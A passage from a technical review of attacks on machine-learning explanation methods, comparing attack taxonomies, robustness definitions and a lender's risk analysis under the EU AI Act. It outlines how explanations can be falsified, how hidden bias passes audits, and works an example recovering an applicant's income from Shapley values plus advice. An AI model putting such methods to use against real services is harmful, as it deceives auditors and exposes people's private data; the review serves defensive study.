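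The experiments used 100 recordings and three networks. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer was the easiest to attack, and SpecTTTra, a network designed to detect AI-generated songs, was the hardest. Changes were easier to hide in dense rock and electronic music than in sparse classical music with silences. The main comparison ranks the networks and attacks but doesn't give the average change in the heatmaps, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve on each network.

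Kitłowski and colleagues call the changes inaudible, but their measurements only partly support this. On PEAQ, a standard measure of audio quality, 0 means no audible difference and −2 means a slightly annoying one. The median score was −0.41 for the convolutional network VGGish, −2.00 for the Audio Spectrogram Transformer and −2.55 for SpecTTTra. Other quality measures were more favourable. The study relies on automatic measures, so a listening test would help settle the question.

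### Which cells are still thin

Researchers have now demonstrated an attack on backpropagation-based explanations for audio, and TSEF adds dual attacks on other signals. There is still little evidence about attacks on LIME or SHAP explanations of signals, because TSEF can't attack these methods directly and Hoedt and colleagues tested only LIME's accuracy.

The table also has no entry for using explanations to mislead a classifier of sequential data, although *MedAttacker* (2021) comes close. It attacks models that predict health risks from patients' records, without access to the models' internals. To choose what to change, it starts by scoring how much each visit and medical code contributes to the prediction. But medical codes are closer to words than to a continuous signal, so the attack may not work on heartbeats or audio.

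The table's privacy cells for signals are empty too, although the EEG study described earlier found that counterfactuals helped with membership inference. None of these newer studies covers copying a signal classifier, reconstructing a signal from its explanation or retraining a classifier to give false explanations. Retraining would probably be the easiest to adapt from images, because a convolutional network that takes spectrograms as input works much like an image network. The method Heo and colleagues used to falsify Grad-CAM heatmaps may therefore need little change.

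## The same attacks under other classifications

TSEF would go in the row for audio and time series in the table by Pachl and colleagues. A hospital could learn from this which kind of data the attack alters, but not that the attacker needs gradients from inside the classifier, or that a cardiologist may see a wrong diagnosis next to a familiar explanation. Four other schemes sort attacks by properties like these.

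### What the four schemes sort by

Baniecki and Biecek sort by mechanism, meaning what the attacker changes. An adversarial example is a changed input, and model manipulation changes the model's weights. Data poisoning changes either the training data or the reference data that an explanation method uses. A backdoor combines a changed model with a trigger in the input. There are smaller categories too, such as the "adversarial model", which the attacker builds to replace the original and deceive an auditor. Each category has a formula. For model manipulation it is

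f → f′ ⇒ g(f, x) ≠ g(f′, x) and f(x) ≈ f′(x) for every x.

Baniecki and Biecek want researchers who study attacks and those who study explanations to share one notation, so that both can see which weaknesses still need fixing.

Noppel and Wressnegger separate what the attacker can change from what the attacker wants. In their 2024 scheme, the attacker can change the input, the model or the whole system. A company changes the whole system, for example, when it takes its explanations from a different model. The attacker's goals define the prediction-preserving, explanation-preserving and dual attacks described earlier. Attacks that change the explanation are also classified by scope. A targeted attack aims for one fixed explanation, an untargeted attack aims for any explanation far from the original, and a semi-targeted attack works out a new target from each original explanation. Heo and colleagues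 tried all three scopes when they highlighted a fixed border, hid the top-ranked pixels and swapped the heatmaps of two classes. Noppel and Wressnegger argue that defenders need to know an attacker's abilities and aims before they can define a robust explanation, and that robust explanations could then help to detect other attacks.

Noppel's 2026 dissertation adds training data to the things an attacker can change, and adds attacks that target the explanation regardless of the prediction. The 2024 paper called control of the whole system the strongest ability, but Noppel now says it doesn't outrank data poisoning, because someone who controls the deployed system may have no access to the training data.

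Few attacks on explanations work through training data alone. In a master's thesis project that Noppel describes, the researchers tried to plant a backdoor for false explanations this way. They had to alter all of the training data, using about 100 rounds of calculation for each batch. The attack failed if the model of graphics card or the order of the batches changed.

Vadillo and colleagues base their classification on the person who reads the output. The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that people see only the input. They call this assumption unrealistic for explainable models because people use such models to check the prediction and the reasoning. Their three main cases are a correct class with a wrong explanation, a wrong class with a wrong explanation, and a wrong class with an explanation that looks right.

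They then consider who the user is and what the explanation is for. When a self-driving car acts before anyone can intervene, the attacker only has to change the prediction. Users with no expertise might accept almost any explanation. An expert would notice most mistakes, so the attacker needs an ambiguous input, such as a photograph of two objects where the heatmap highlights the less important one.

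Vadillo and colleagues didn't test these scenarios, but Baniecki and Biecek cite two user studies that support the general idea. In one, 140 crowd workers gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had judged film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them. In the other, people trusted a model less when its explanation mentioned race or gender.

Oksuz and colleagues sort privacy attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation, because they find the label "black-box" too vague. They distinguish five acquisition paths:

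- **Released by the target.** The service returns an explanation for the attacker's own query, as in Milli and colleagues' attack.
- **Derived by the attacker.** The attacker works out an explanation from the target's predictions or from a substitute model, so the service doesn't have to provide one.
- **Disclosed at second hand.** The attacker obtains a report made for someone else, through theft, interception or sharing.
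- **Privileged access.** The attacker uses information that normally only developers or the model's owner can see, such as how strongly a training record influences its own prediction.
- **Released global artefact.** The owner publishes a simple model that explains the original one, and anyone can study it.

According to their table entries, 21 of the 25 attacks use explanations released by the target. Four use explanations derived by the attacker, three use second-hand reports, one uses privileged access, and one uses global artefacts. Some attacks use more than one path. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the path a provider can close most easily, by no longer returning explanations.

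### Eight attacks under four schemes

The table classifies one attack from each group covered so far. Its columns follow, in order, the schemes of Baniecki and Biecek, Noppel and Wressnegger, Vadillo and colleagues, and Oksuz and colleagues. Where these researchers didn't classify an attack, the entry applies their definitions. Oksuz and colleagues leave out attacks that only falsify explanations or mislead classifiers, so their column shows in brackets the path such an attacker would need.

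| Attack | Mechanism | Change, goal and scope | What the person sees | Acquisition path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski: image with a chosen heatmap | Adversarial example | Input, prediction-preserving, targeted | Correct class, wrong explanation | (Privileged access) |
| Zhang: wrong class with the usual heatmap | Adversarial example | Input, explanation-preserving | Wrong class, explanation looks right | (Privileged access) |
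| Slack: bias hidden from LIME and SHAP | Adversarial model | System, prediction-preserving, targeted | Correct class, wrong explanation | (None needed, as the attacker owns the model) |
| Milli: model copied from gradients | – | – | – | Released by the target |
| Luo: customer's data from Shapley values | – | – | – | Released by the target, then second hand |
| Ivankay: synonym swaps | Adversarial example | Input, prediction-preserving, untargeted | Correct class, wrong explanation | (Released by the target) |
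| Li and Pang: changed graph edges | Adversarial example | Input, prediction-preserving, untargeted | Correct class, wrong explanation | (Released by the target) |
| TSEF: altered heartbeat | Adversarial example | Input, dual, targeted | Wrong class, explanation looks right | (Privileged access) |

The attacks by Milli and Luo do not fit the first three schemes, which all assume that the attacker changes something to deceive someone. Baniecki and Biecek do list two membership inference attacks, but they enter a dash in place of the change.

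Baniecki and Biecek's formula for an adversarial example requires the prediction to stay the same. Zhang's attack and TSEF therefore don't fit it, although Baniecki and Biecek list Zhang's attack under it. They have only one formula for changed inputs but three for backdoors, and those three match Noppel and Wressnegger's three goals.

TSEF's classification also depends on whether one goes by its objective or its experiments. Its objective makes it a dual attack, but most of its experiments came close to preserving a correct explanation.

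Slack's attack fits poorly into the classification by Vadillo and colleagues. They classify hidden bias as a correct class with a wrong explanation, where "wrong" means different from the explanation a person would give. But someone asked why a defendant is likely to reoffend would probably not answer "race". The false explanation might then match the person's reasons better than the true one does, and by Vadillo and colleagues' formula there would be no attack. They compare the model's explanation with a person's reasons, but an auditor needs to compare it with the model's actual reasons.

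The schemes differ most in how they classify attacks on data. In 2021, Zhang, Gao and Su changed the explanations of chosen records by surrounding them with poisoned training records. Pachl and colleagues and Noppel and Wressnegger both class this attack as model manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek call it data poisoning in one table and cite it as a backdoor in another. Noppel reclassified it as dataset manipulation in 2026. Most of these labels are defensible, because the attacker changes the data to change the model.

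Laberge and colleagues' biased sample is harder to place, because it changes neither the model nor the input. Pachl and colleagues write an explanation as g(f, x), which has no symbol for the reference data. That may be why they put attacks on reference data in two different columns. Baniecki and Biecek can write this attack as a change from a dataset X to X′. The notation of Oksuz and colleagues is the clearest here:

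e(x) = φ(f, x; R),

where φ is the explanation method and R is anything else it uses, such as reference records or training examples.

A manipulated model can also look unchanged in more than one way. Baniecki and Biecek describe model manipulation as preserving the model's performance, but their formula requires every prediction to stay similar. Noppel and Wressnegger treat these two conditions, accuracy and agreement, as separate. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if their mistakes don't overlap. The small accuracy losses that Heo and colleagues report therefore don't show how many individual predictions changed.

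A final difficulty is that some honest developers do almost the same thing as Heo's attacker. They train a model to match heatmaps drawn by experts, so that it uses the object in a picture and not the background. As in Heo's attack, the training loss combines an accuracy term with a penalty on the heatmap. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that such training could accidentally falsify the heatmap while the model keeps using the background.

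### Defining a robust explanation

Noppel and Wressnegger also use their scheme to organise definitions of robustness. Each definition says which altered inputs x′ count and how similar the explanations of x and x′ must then be. The definition can cover every x′, only those within a distance δ of x, only those with the same predicted class, or only those that meet both conditions. The two explanations may have to be identical, differ by at most a fixed amount ε, or satisfy a Lipschitz bound:

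d(g(f, x), g(f, x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′).

Here d is a distance and K is a fixed number. Combining the four options with the three requirements gives 12 definitions. Noppel and Wressnegger consider three of them too strict to be useful, including the one that requires every input to get the same explanation.

Some definitions imply others. Suppose the Lipschitz bound holds for every x′ within distance δ of x. Then d(x, x′) is at most δ, so

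d(g(f, x), g(f, x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′) ≤ K · δ.

The explanation can't change by more than Kδ. (The 2024 paper states this result with an inequality the wrong way round, but its proof is correct, and so is the version in Noppel's dissertation.)

In the loan example, each Shapley value changes by its weight times the change in its feature. The weights are 2 and −1, so K = 2 works. Moving the applicant from (0.5, 2) to (0.9, 1.8) covers a distance of about 0.45, so the Shapley values can change by at most 0.89. They change by 0.8 and 0.2, a distance of 0.82.

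The implication doesn't work in reverse. In the earlier model that takes the larger of two pixels, the gradient is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so two explanations never differ by more than about 1.41. But going from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) swaps the gradient over a distance of only 0.014, which would require K = 100. With pixels ten times closer together, K would have to be 1,000. No K is large enough for every pair. (The full definitions also allow rescaling one of the explanations before comparing them, which these examples leave out.)

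Another of their results applies only when inputs vary continuously. If the Lipschitz bound holds for all pairs of nearby inputs, it also holds for distant pairs, because small steps connect them. Text and graphs don't always allow such steps, since no word is halfway between "good" and "decent" and no graph has half an edge, so a guarantee proved this way for images may not hold for them.

Papers define "attributional robustness" differently. In a 2020 paper by Wang and others, it means a Lipschitz bound. Ivankay and colleagues use it to mean a limit on how far explanations may differ between nearby inputs of the same class. The two-pixel model can never satisfy Wang's definition, but it can satisfy Ivankay's if the limit is loose enough.

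No definition suits every defender. Requiring similar explanations only for nearby inputs of the same class is enough to counter prediction-preserving attacks, but it doesn't limit dual attacks. Extending the requirement to all nearby inputs keeps explanations similar when the class changes, which is what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. A defender could instead require the explanation to change noticeably whenever the class does, but that would help a dual attacker who just wants a different explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger leave the extent of these conflicts as an open question.

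### What each label predicts

Data type is a good guide to what counts as a small change, whether to pixels, words or edges, and therefore to how the attacker searches. It is much less useful for predicting whether an attack will succeed. For example, Shokri and colleagues' membership attack worked on two tabular datasets and failed on two others.

Oksuz and colleagues concluded that the name of an explanation method is a poor guide to how much the method leaks. They cite DeepLeak, which found that properties such as an explanation's sensitivity and sparsity predict leakage more directly than the type of method does.

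One reason is that the same name can refer to very different outputs. Noppel points out that the standard gradient heatmap uses absolute values, and that software usually rescales heatmaps so that the highest value is 1 and the lowest is 0. The raw gradient in the loan example, (2, −1), reveals the whole model apart from a constant. Taking absolute values gives (2, 1), and rescaling gives (1, 0), which reveals only that income has the larger weight. A lender that returns the raw gradient and one that returns the rescaled version would still be in the same cell of Pachl and colleagues' table.

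Classifying attacks by what the explanation does for the attacker is more informative. Oksuz and colleagues found six uses: an explanation can supply gradients, locate the decision boundary, guide further queries, give a copied model more to learn from, reveal whether a record was in the training data, or encode the private input. SHAP guides queries in AUTOLYCUS but encodes the customer's data in Luo's attack. Rounding the SHAP values slightly might do little to hinder AUTOLYCUS, since the most important features would usually stay the same, but it would limit how precisely Luo's attack could recover a number.

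The name of the explanation method is more useful for predicting attacks that falsify explanations, because many of these attacks work only against the method they were designed for.

Access and acquisition path determine whether an attacker can carry out an attack. If a bank gives each customer one counterfactual and nothing else, Milli's attacker can't get the gradients and Luo's can't get Shapley values. The attacks by Dombrowski and Zhang, like TSEF, need the model's internals, so an outsider would first have to build a good copy of the model, and the altered input might not work on the original. Pachl and colleagues discuss access in their text but don't include it in their table. Baniecki and Biecek record whether an attack is specific to neural networks, as 14 of their 25 are. This is only a rough substitute for recording access, because a customer can use a neural network without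 seeing its gradients.

The path also shows whose data is at risk. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to name the person who sends the query, the person the record describes, and the attacker. Luo's attacker sends the queries but reads another customer's report, so limiting queries would not help once the attacker had that report.

However, a provider can't predict from the path alone how well an attack will work. Pawelczyk and colleagues' attacker got counterfactuals directly from the service in every test, but the results varied widely.

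### Cells filled since March 2024

Many cells that Pachl and colleagues left empty now have an entry. Oksuz and colleagues searched for privacy attacks up to August 2026, so the privacy columns are the easiest to update. There is no equally good source for attacks that falsify explanations. Noppel's tables include attacks up to 2026 but don't record the data type, which is needed to place an attack in the right row.

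| Data and explanation method | Attack type | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs, local | Model extraction | EGSteal |
| Images, counterfactual | Membership inference | XposedMIA, using DiVE |
| Tabular, backpropagation-based | Membership inference | Shokri's attack, which the 2024 table lists under images |
| Tabular, perturbation-based | Membership inference | XposedMIA, using LIME |
| Tabular, perturbation-based | Model extraction | AUTOLYCUS |
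| Tabular, global | Membership inference | Naretto's attack on published surrogate models |
| Time series, counterfactual (no row in 2024) | Membership inference | The study of EEG recordings |
| Time series, backpropagation-based | Misleading the classifier | TSEF |
| Images, concept-based | Misleading the classifier | Sridhar's attack, with only two altered pictures as examples |
| Any data, counterfactual | Model inversion | None of the 25 privacy studies |
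| Graphs | Membership inference and model inversion | None of the 25 |
| Audio and time series | Model extraction and model inversion | None of the 25 |
| Text | All three privacy attacks | None of the 25 |

TSEF's entry follows the practice of Pachl and colleagues, who list Zhang's joint attack both as misleading a classifier and as falsifying an explanation. Some of the other entries, such as the one for Shokri's attack, correct the 2024 table rather than reflect new research.

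Noppel's updated tables also have a column for self-explainable models, which includes one attack from 2025. This addition matters because the 2024 table had very few papers on such models.

The last four rows are a better guide to neglected topics than the 2024 table, but they don't prove that nobody has tried these attacks. Oksuz and colleagues started from papers they already had and searched for missing ones, but didn't attempt a full systematic review. They also left out studies that described the attacker too vaguely to show how the explanation was obtained.

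## Using a classification in risk analysis and testing

Pachl and colleagues wrote their table for four groups of readers. Developers can check early in design which attacks researchers have published against their kind of data and explanation method. Evaluators can use it to assess risks and choose attacks to try on the finished system. Researchers can look for gaps, and users can learn that an explanation may be incomplete or falsified. Users probably benefit least, because few people will look up attacks before reading an explanation such as a bank's reasons for refusing them a loan.

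### From requirements to testing

Pachl and colleagues also explain what a developer should do at each stage of the life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI concepts and terms. At the start, the developer finds out who needs an explanation and why, for example because of a law or a business goal, and plans to reveal no more than that purpose requires. The developer then uses the table to revise the system's risk analysis, because an explanation can expose the model's logic or private data, and someone could falsify it.

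The next step is to choose an explanation method and countermeasures. Pachl and colleagues suggest adversarial training, role-based access rights, and digital signatures on explanations. Finally, testers check that the explanation gives its intended readers the information they need and nothing more. They also try the attacks in the table and any newer ones they can find.

A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed a report since the company signed it. If an attacker altered the input or the model beforehand, the company would sign a false explanation.

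These steps end with verification and validation, before anyone uses the system. The standard's life cycle continues through deployment, operation and retirement, when reports accumulate in storage and customers pass them on. A developer who followed only the published steps could therefore finish without a plan for protecting the reports.

### How much a lender has to explain

Suppose a lender in the EU gives every applicant a counterfactual and a SHAP value for each feature, and keeps a copy of each report. The lender first has to decide whether applicants need this much detail.

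Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

In the version adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the lender, to interpret and properly use its output. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

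None of these articles requires SHAP or exact scores. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and lenders generally list no more than four. An EU lender might also be able to give a short list of reasons, though courts may decide that Article 86 requires more.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these duties. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 13 and 15 apply to systems like the lender's from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review gives the original date as 2 August 2026 and lists credit assessment among the uses with the later deadline. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

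Article 86 seems to apply already. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. However, the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to credit assessment until December 2027. A lender could argue that applicants can't use the right before then.

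### Looking up the lender's cells

The lender's data is tabular, so it belongs in the table's block for text and numbers. SHAP is in the row for local, perturbation-based methods, which lists eight papers. Three are about text classifiers and one is about malware. The other four include Duddu and Boutet's attack, which infers sex or race from explanations, and Slack and colleagues' method of hiding a biased model. The row for counterfactuals lists five papers on copying models, privacy, and giving one group advice that is easier to follow.

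A lender who stopped there would miss AUTOLYCUS, which copies a model through SHAP values, and Luo and colleagues' attack, which recovers an applicant's income from those values. The table omits AUTOLYCUS and lists Luo's paper under global, backpropagation-based methods. Laberge and colleagues' attack, which falsifies SHAP values through a biased choice of reference records, is in yet another row. Searching the whole block for every paper that uses Shapley values or counterfactuals is safer than relying on the row labels.

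### Who can obtain which explanation

An applicant receives their own report from the lender, and a rival can get one by posing as an applicant. The table's entries mostly describe this situation.

A rival that can submit altered applications does not need the reports, because it can search for a counterfactual using the lender's decisions alone. Oksuz and colleagues describe a membership inference attack on image classifiers that return only a label. The attacker works out which features matter and uses them to choose up to 500 queries. The attack identifies some training records with high confidence, but only by concentrating on those that are especially easy to recognise. Removing the explanations from the lender's service would not stop this kind of attack.

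Stolen reports are a separate risk because the thief learns about someone else. The lender's two explanations can also reveal more together than either does alone. In the earlier loan example, the score is 2a − b, where a is income and b is debt. Suppose a thief obtains a report that omits the applicant's data and contains only the Shapley values, (1, −2), and advice to raise income by 0.4 and cut debt by 0.2. The thief doesn't know the weights, but knows that the model is linear, that the averages and the cutoff are all 0, and that the advice is the shortest route to approval.

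The Shapley values add up to −1, so the applicant needs 1 more point. On the shortest route, each feature changes in proportion to its weight, which gives

wᵢ = points needed · δᵢ / Σ δⱼ²,

where δᵢ is the recommended change in feature i. The squared changes add up to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, so the weights are 0.4/0.2 = 2 and −0.2/0.2 = −1. Dividing the Shapley values by these weights gives the applicant's income, 0.5, and debt, 2.

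Neither half of the report would have been enough alone, because the Shapley values don't contain the weights and the advice reveals only that 2a − b equals −1, which is true of many applicants. Real credit models are usually more complicated, but a test that examines each explanation separately could still miss this kind of leak. Oksuz and colleagues likewise recommend testing all of a service's outputs together.

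The danger depends on where the thief finds the report. Someone who breaks into the lender's main database can read the applications themselves. Explanations add more risk when they are sent separately from the applications, for example by email or through a broker, and when staff assume that a list of scores is harmless.

### Tests and controls for the lender

The next table applies the five acquisition paths to the lender. The controls largely follow the recommendations of Oksuz and colleagues, and the tests adapt their advice on evaluation to this case.

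| Acquisition path | Possible attacker | What to test | Controls | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released by the target | An applicant, or a rival posing as one | Copy the model with and without explanations, using the same number of queries | Less exact explanations, identity checks, query limits | Attacks that need only a few queries |
| Derived by the attacker | A rival who sees only decisions | Attack the service with explanations switched off | Limits on queries and on the detail of predictions | Learning from the decisions themselves |
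| Disclosed at second hand | A thief, or someone an applicant trusted with a report | Try to recover income and debt from sample reports | Encryption, restricted access, early deletion, access logs | Misuse of reports that applicants share |
| Privileged access | An employee, contractor or auditor | Check who can read or change the model, training data and reference records | Separate permissions and access logs | Misuse by people who need access |
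| Released global artefact | Anyone, if the lender publishes a simplified model | Run membership inference before publication | Publish less, or nothing | Attacks on copies already in circulation |

Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries in the copying test. A final fidelity figure alone might not show whether explanations reduced the number of queries needed by 10 or by a million. If a copy reaches 95% fidelity after 40 queries with explanations and 50 without, withholding explanations will do little to keep the model secret.

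The membership test needs many people to measure success at a low false-positive rate. With 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means one mistake, so one unusual applicant could decide the result. With 10,000, it means ten. Members and non-members should be the same kind of applicant and come from the same period, or the attack may learn to distinguish records by their source instead of their membership. The lender should report results for unusual customers separately, because their records often leak more than the average record.

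### Why no defence covers every path

Many defences protect only one of the sources of information an attacker could use. Adding noise to an explanation leaves the prediction visible, and MemGuard adds noise only to the confidence scores, so the explanation is still exposed. Encryption protects a stored report, but it doesn't stop a customer from applying for loans and using the responses to copy the model.

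Differentially private training comes closest to covering every path, because its guarantee holds whether an applicant requests the explanation, a rival reconstructs it or a thief steals it. But it protects only the training records, and not from an employee who can read them directly.

SHAP also needs reference records, probably from past customers, and training the model with differential privacy doesn't by itself protect them. Oksuz and colleagues cite a method by Patel and others that adds differential privacy to this step too.

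Other defences have been tested against only some of the lender's risks, or not at all.

The results for XRand, which randomises feature importance scores, cover only attackers who use explanations to place backdoors. Access control with limited storage times addresses stolen reports most directly, but Oksuz and colleagues list it only as a proposal. That matters less than it would for a new algorithm, because encryption and access logs are ordinary security measures.

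The lender therefore needs to combine several defenses. Replacing exact SHAP values with a few main reasons would make it harder to copy the model or recover applicants' data. Identity checks would make repeated applications harder, and deleting reports early would leave less data to steal. However, an applicant who disputes a refusal may need the original report as evidence.

### Explanations as evidence for an assessor

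All of these controls protect the lender or its customers from someone else. The lender can also be the attacker, and it doesn't need an acquisition path because it produces the explanations. A lender is unlikely to list itself as a threat in its own risk analysis, so a regulator has to do a separate one.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) addressed this problem in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, a January 2025 white paper for specialists, including members of committees working out how to apply the AI Act. BSI accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models. But it questions whether post-hoc explanations are secure and reliable enough for assessing AI products or protecting consumers.

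Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists two of the problems. Different methods can explain the same prediction differently, as the gradient and the Shapley values did in the loan example. Explanations can also be manipulated, and Slack and colleagues' hidden-bias attack shows how a company could do this to pass an audit.

The white paper's doubts are justified when the company under assessment controls the model, the explanation method and the reference data. They are less justified when an assessor can inspect the model and choose the records independently. Even then, comparing decisions on real records that differ only in sex or race gives more direct evidence of discrimination than a SHAP chart.

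Pachl and colleagues, two of whom work for a testing company, are more favourable. They argue that explanations are too useful to give up and may sometimes be necessary to meet transparency duties. The two positions are compatible, because a bank can owe an applicant an explanation even if an assessor shouldn't accept that explanation as proof that the bank's model is fair.

### Explanations in public attack taxonomies

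An evaluator who starts from an official list of attacks will find only part of this subject. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, divides attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Model copying and membership inference both fit this division, whether or not the attacker uses explanations. The taxonomy also mentions Severi and colleagues' explanation-guided backdoor as an example of poisoning.

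It has no class for falsified explanations. Its evasion class covers attacks that make a model give a wrong prediction, so an attack that falsifies the heatmap for a CT scan but leaves the diagnosis correct doesn't fit.

Article 15 of the AI Act leaves a similar uncertainty. The 2024 text describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, but the model diagnosed that scan correctly, so the scan may not qualify. A separate clause requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs, which could include its explanations. That clause wouldn't cover a lender that falsifies its own system's explanations, because the lender isn't a third party.
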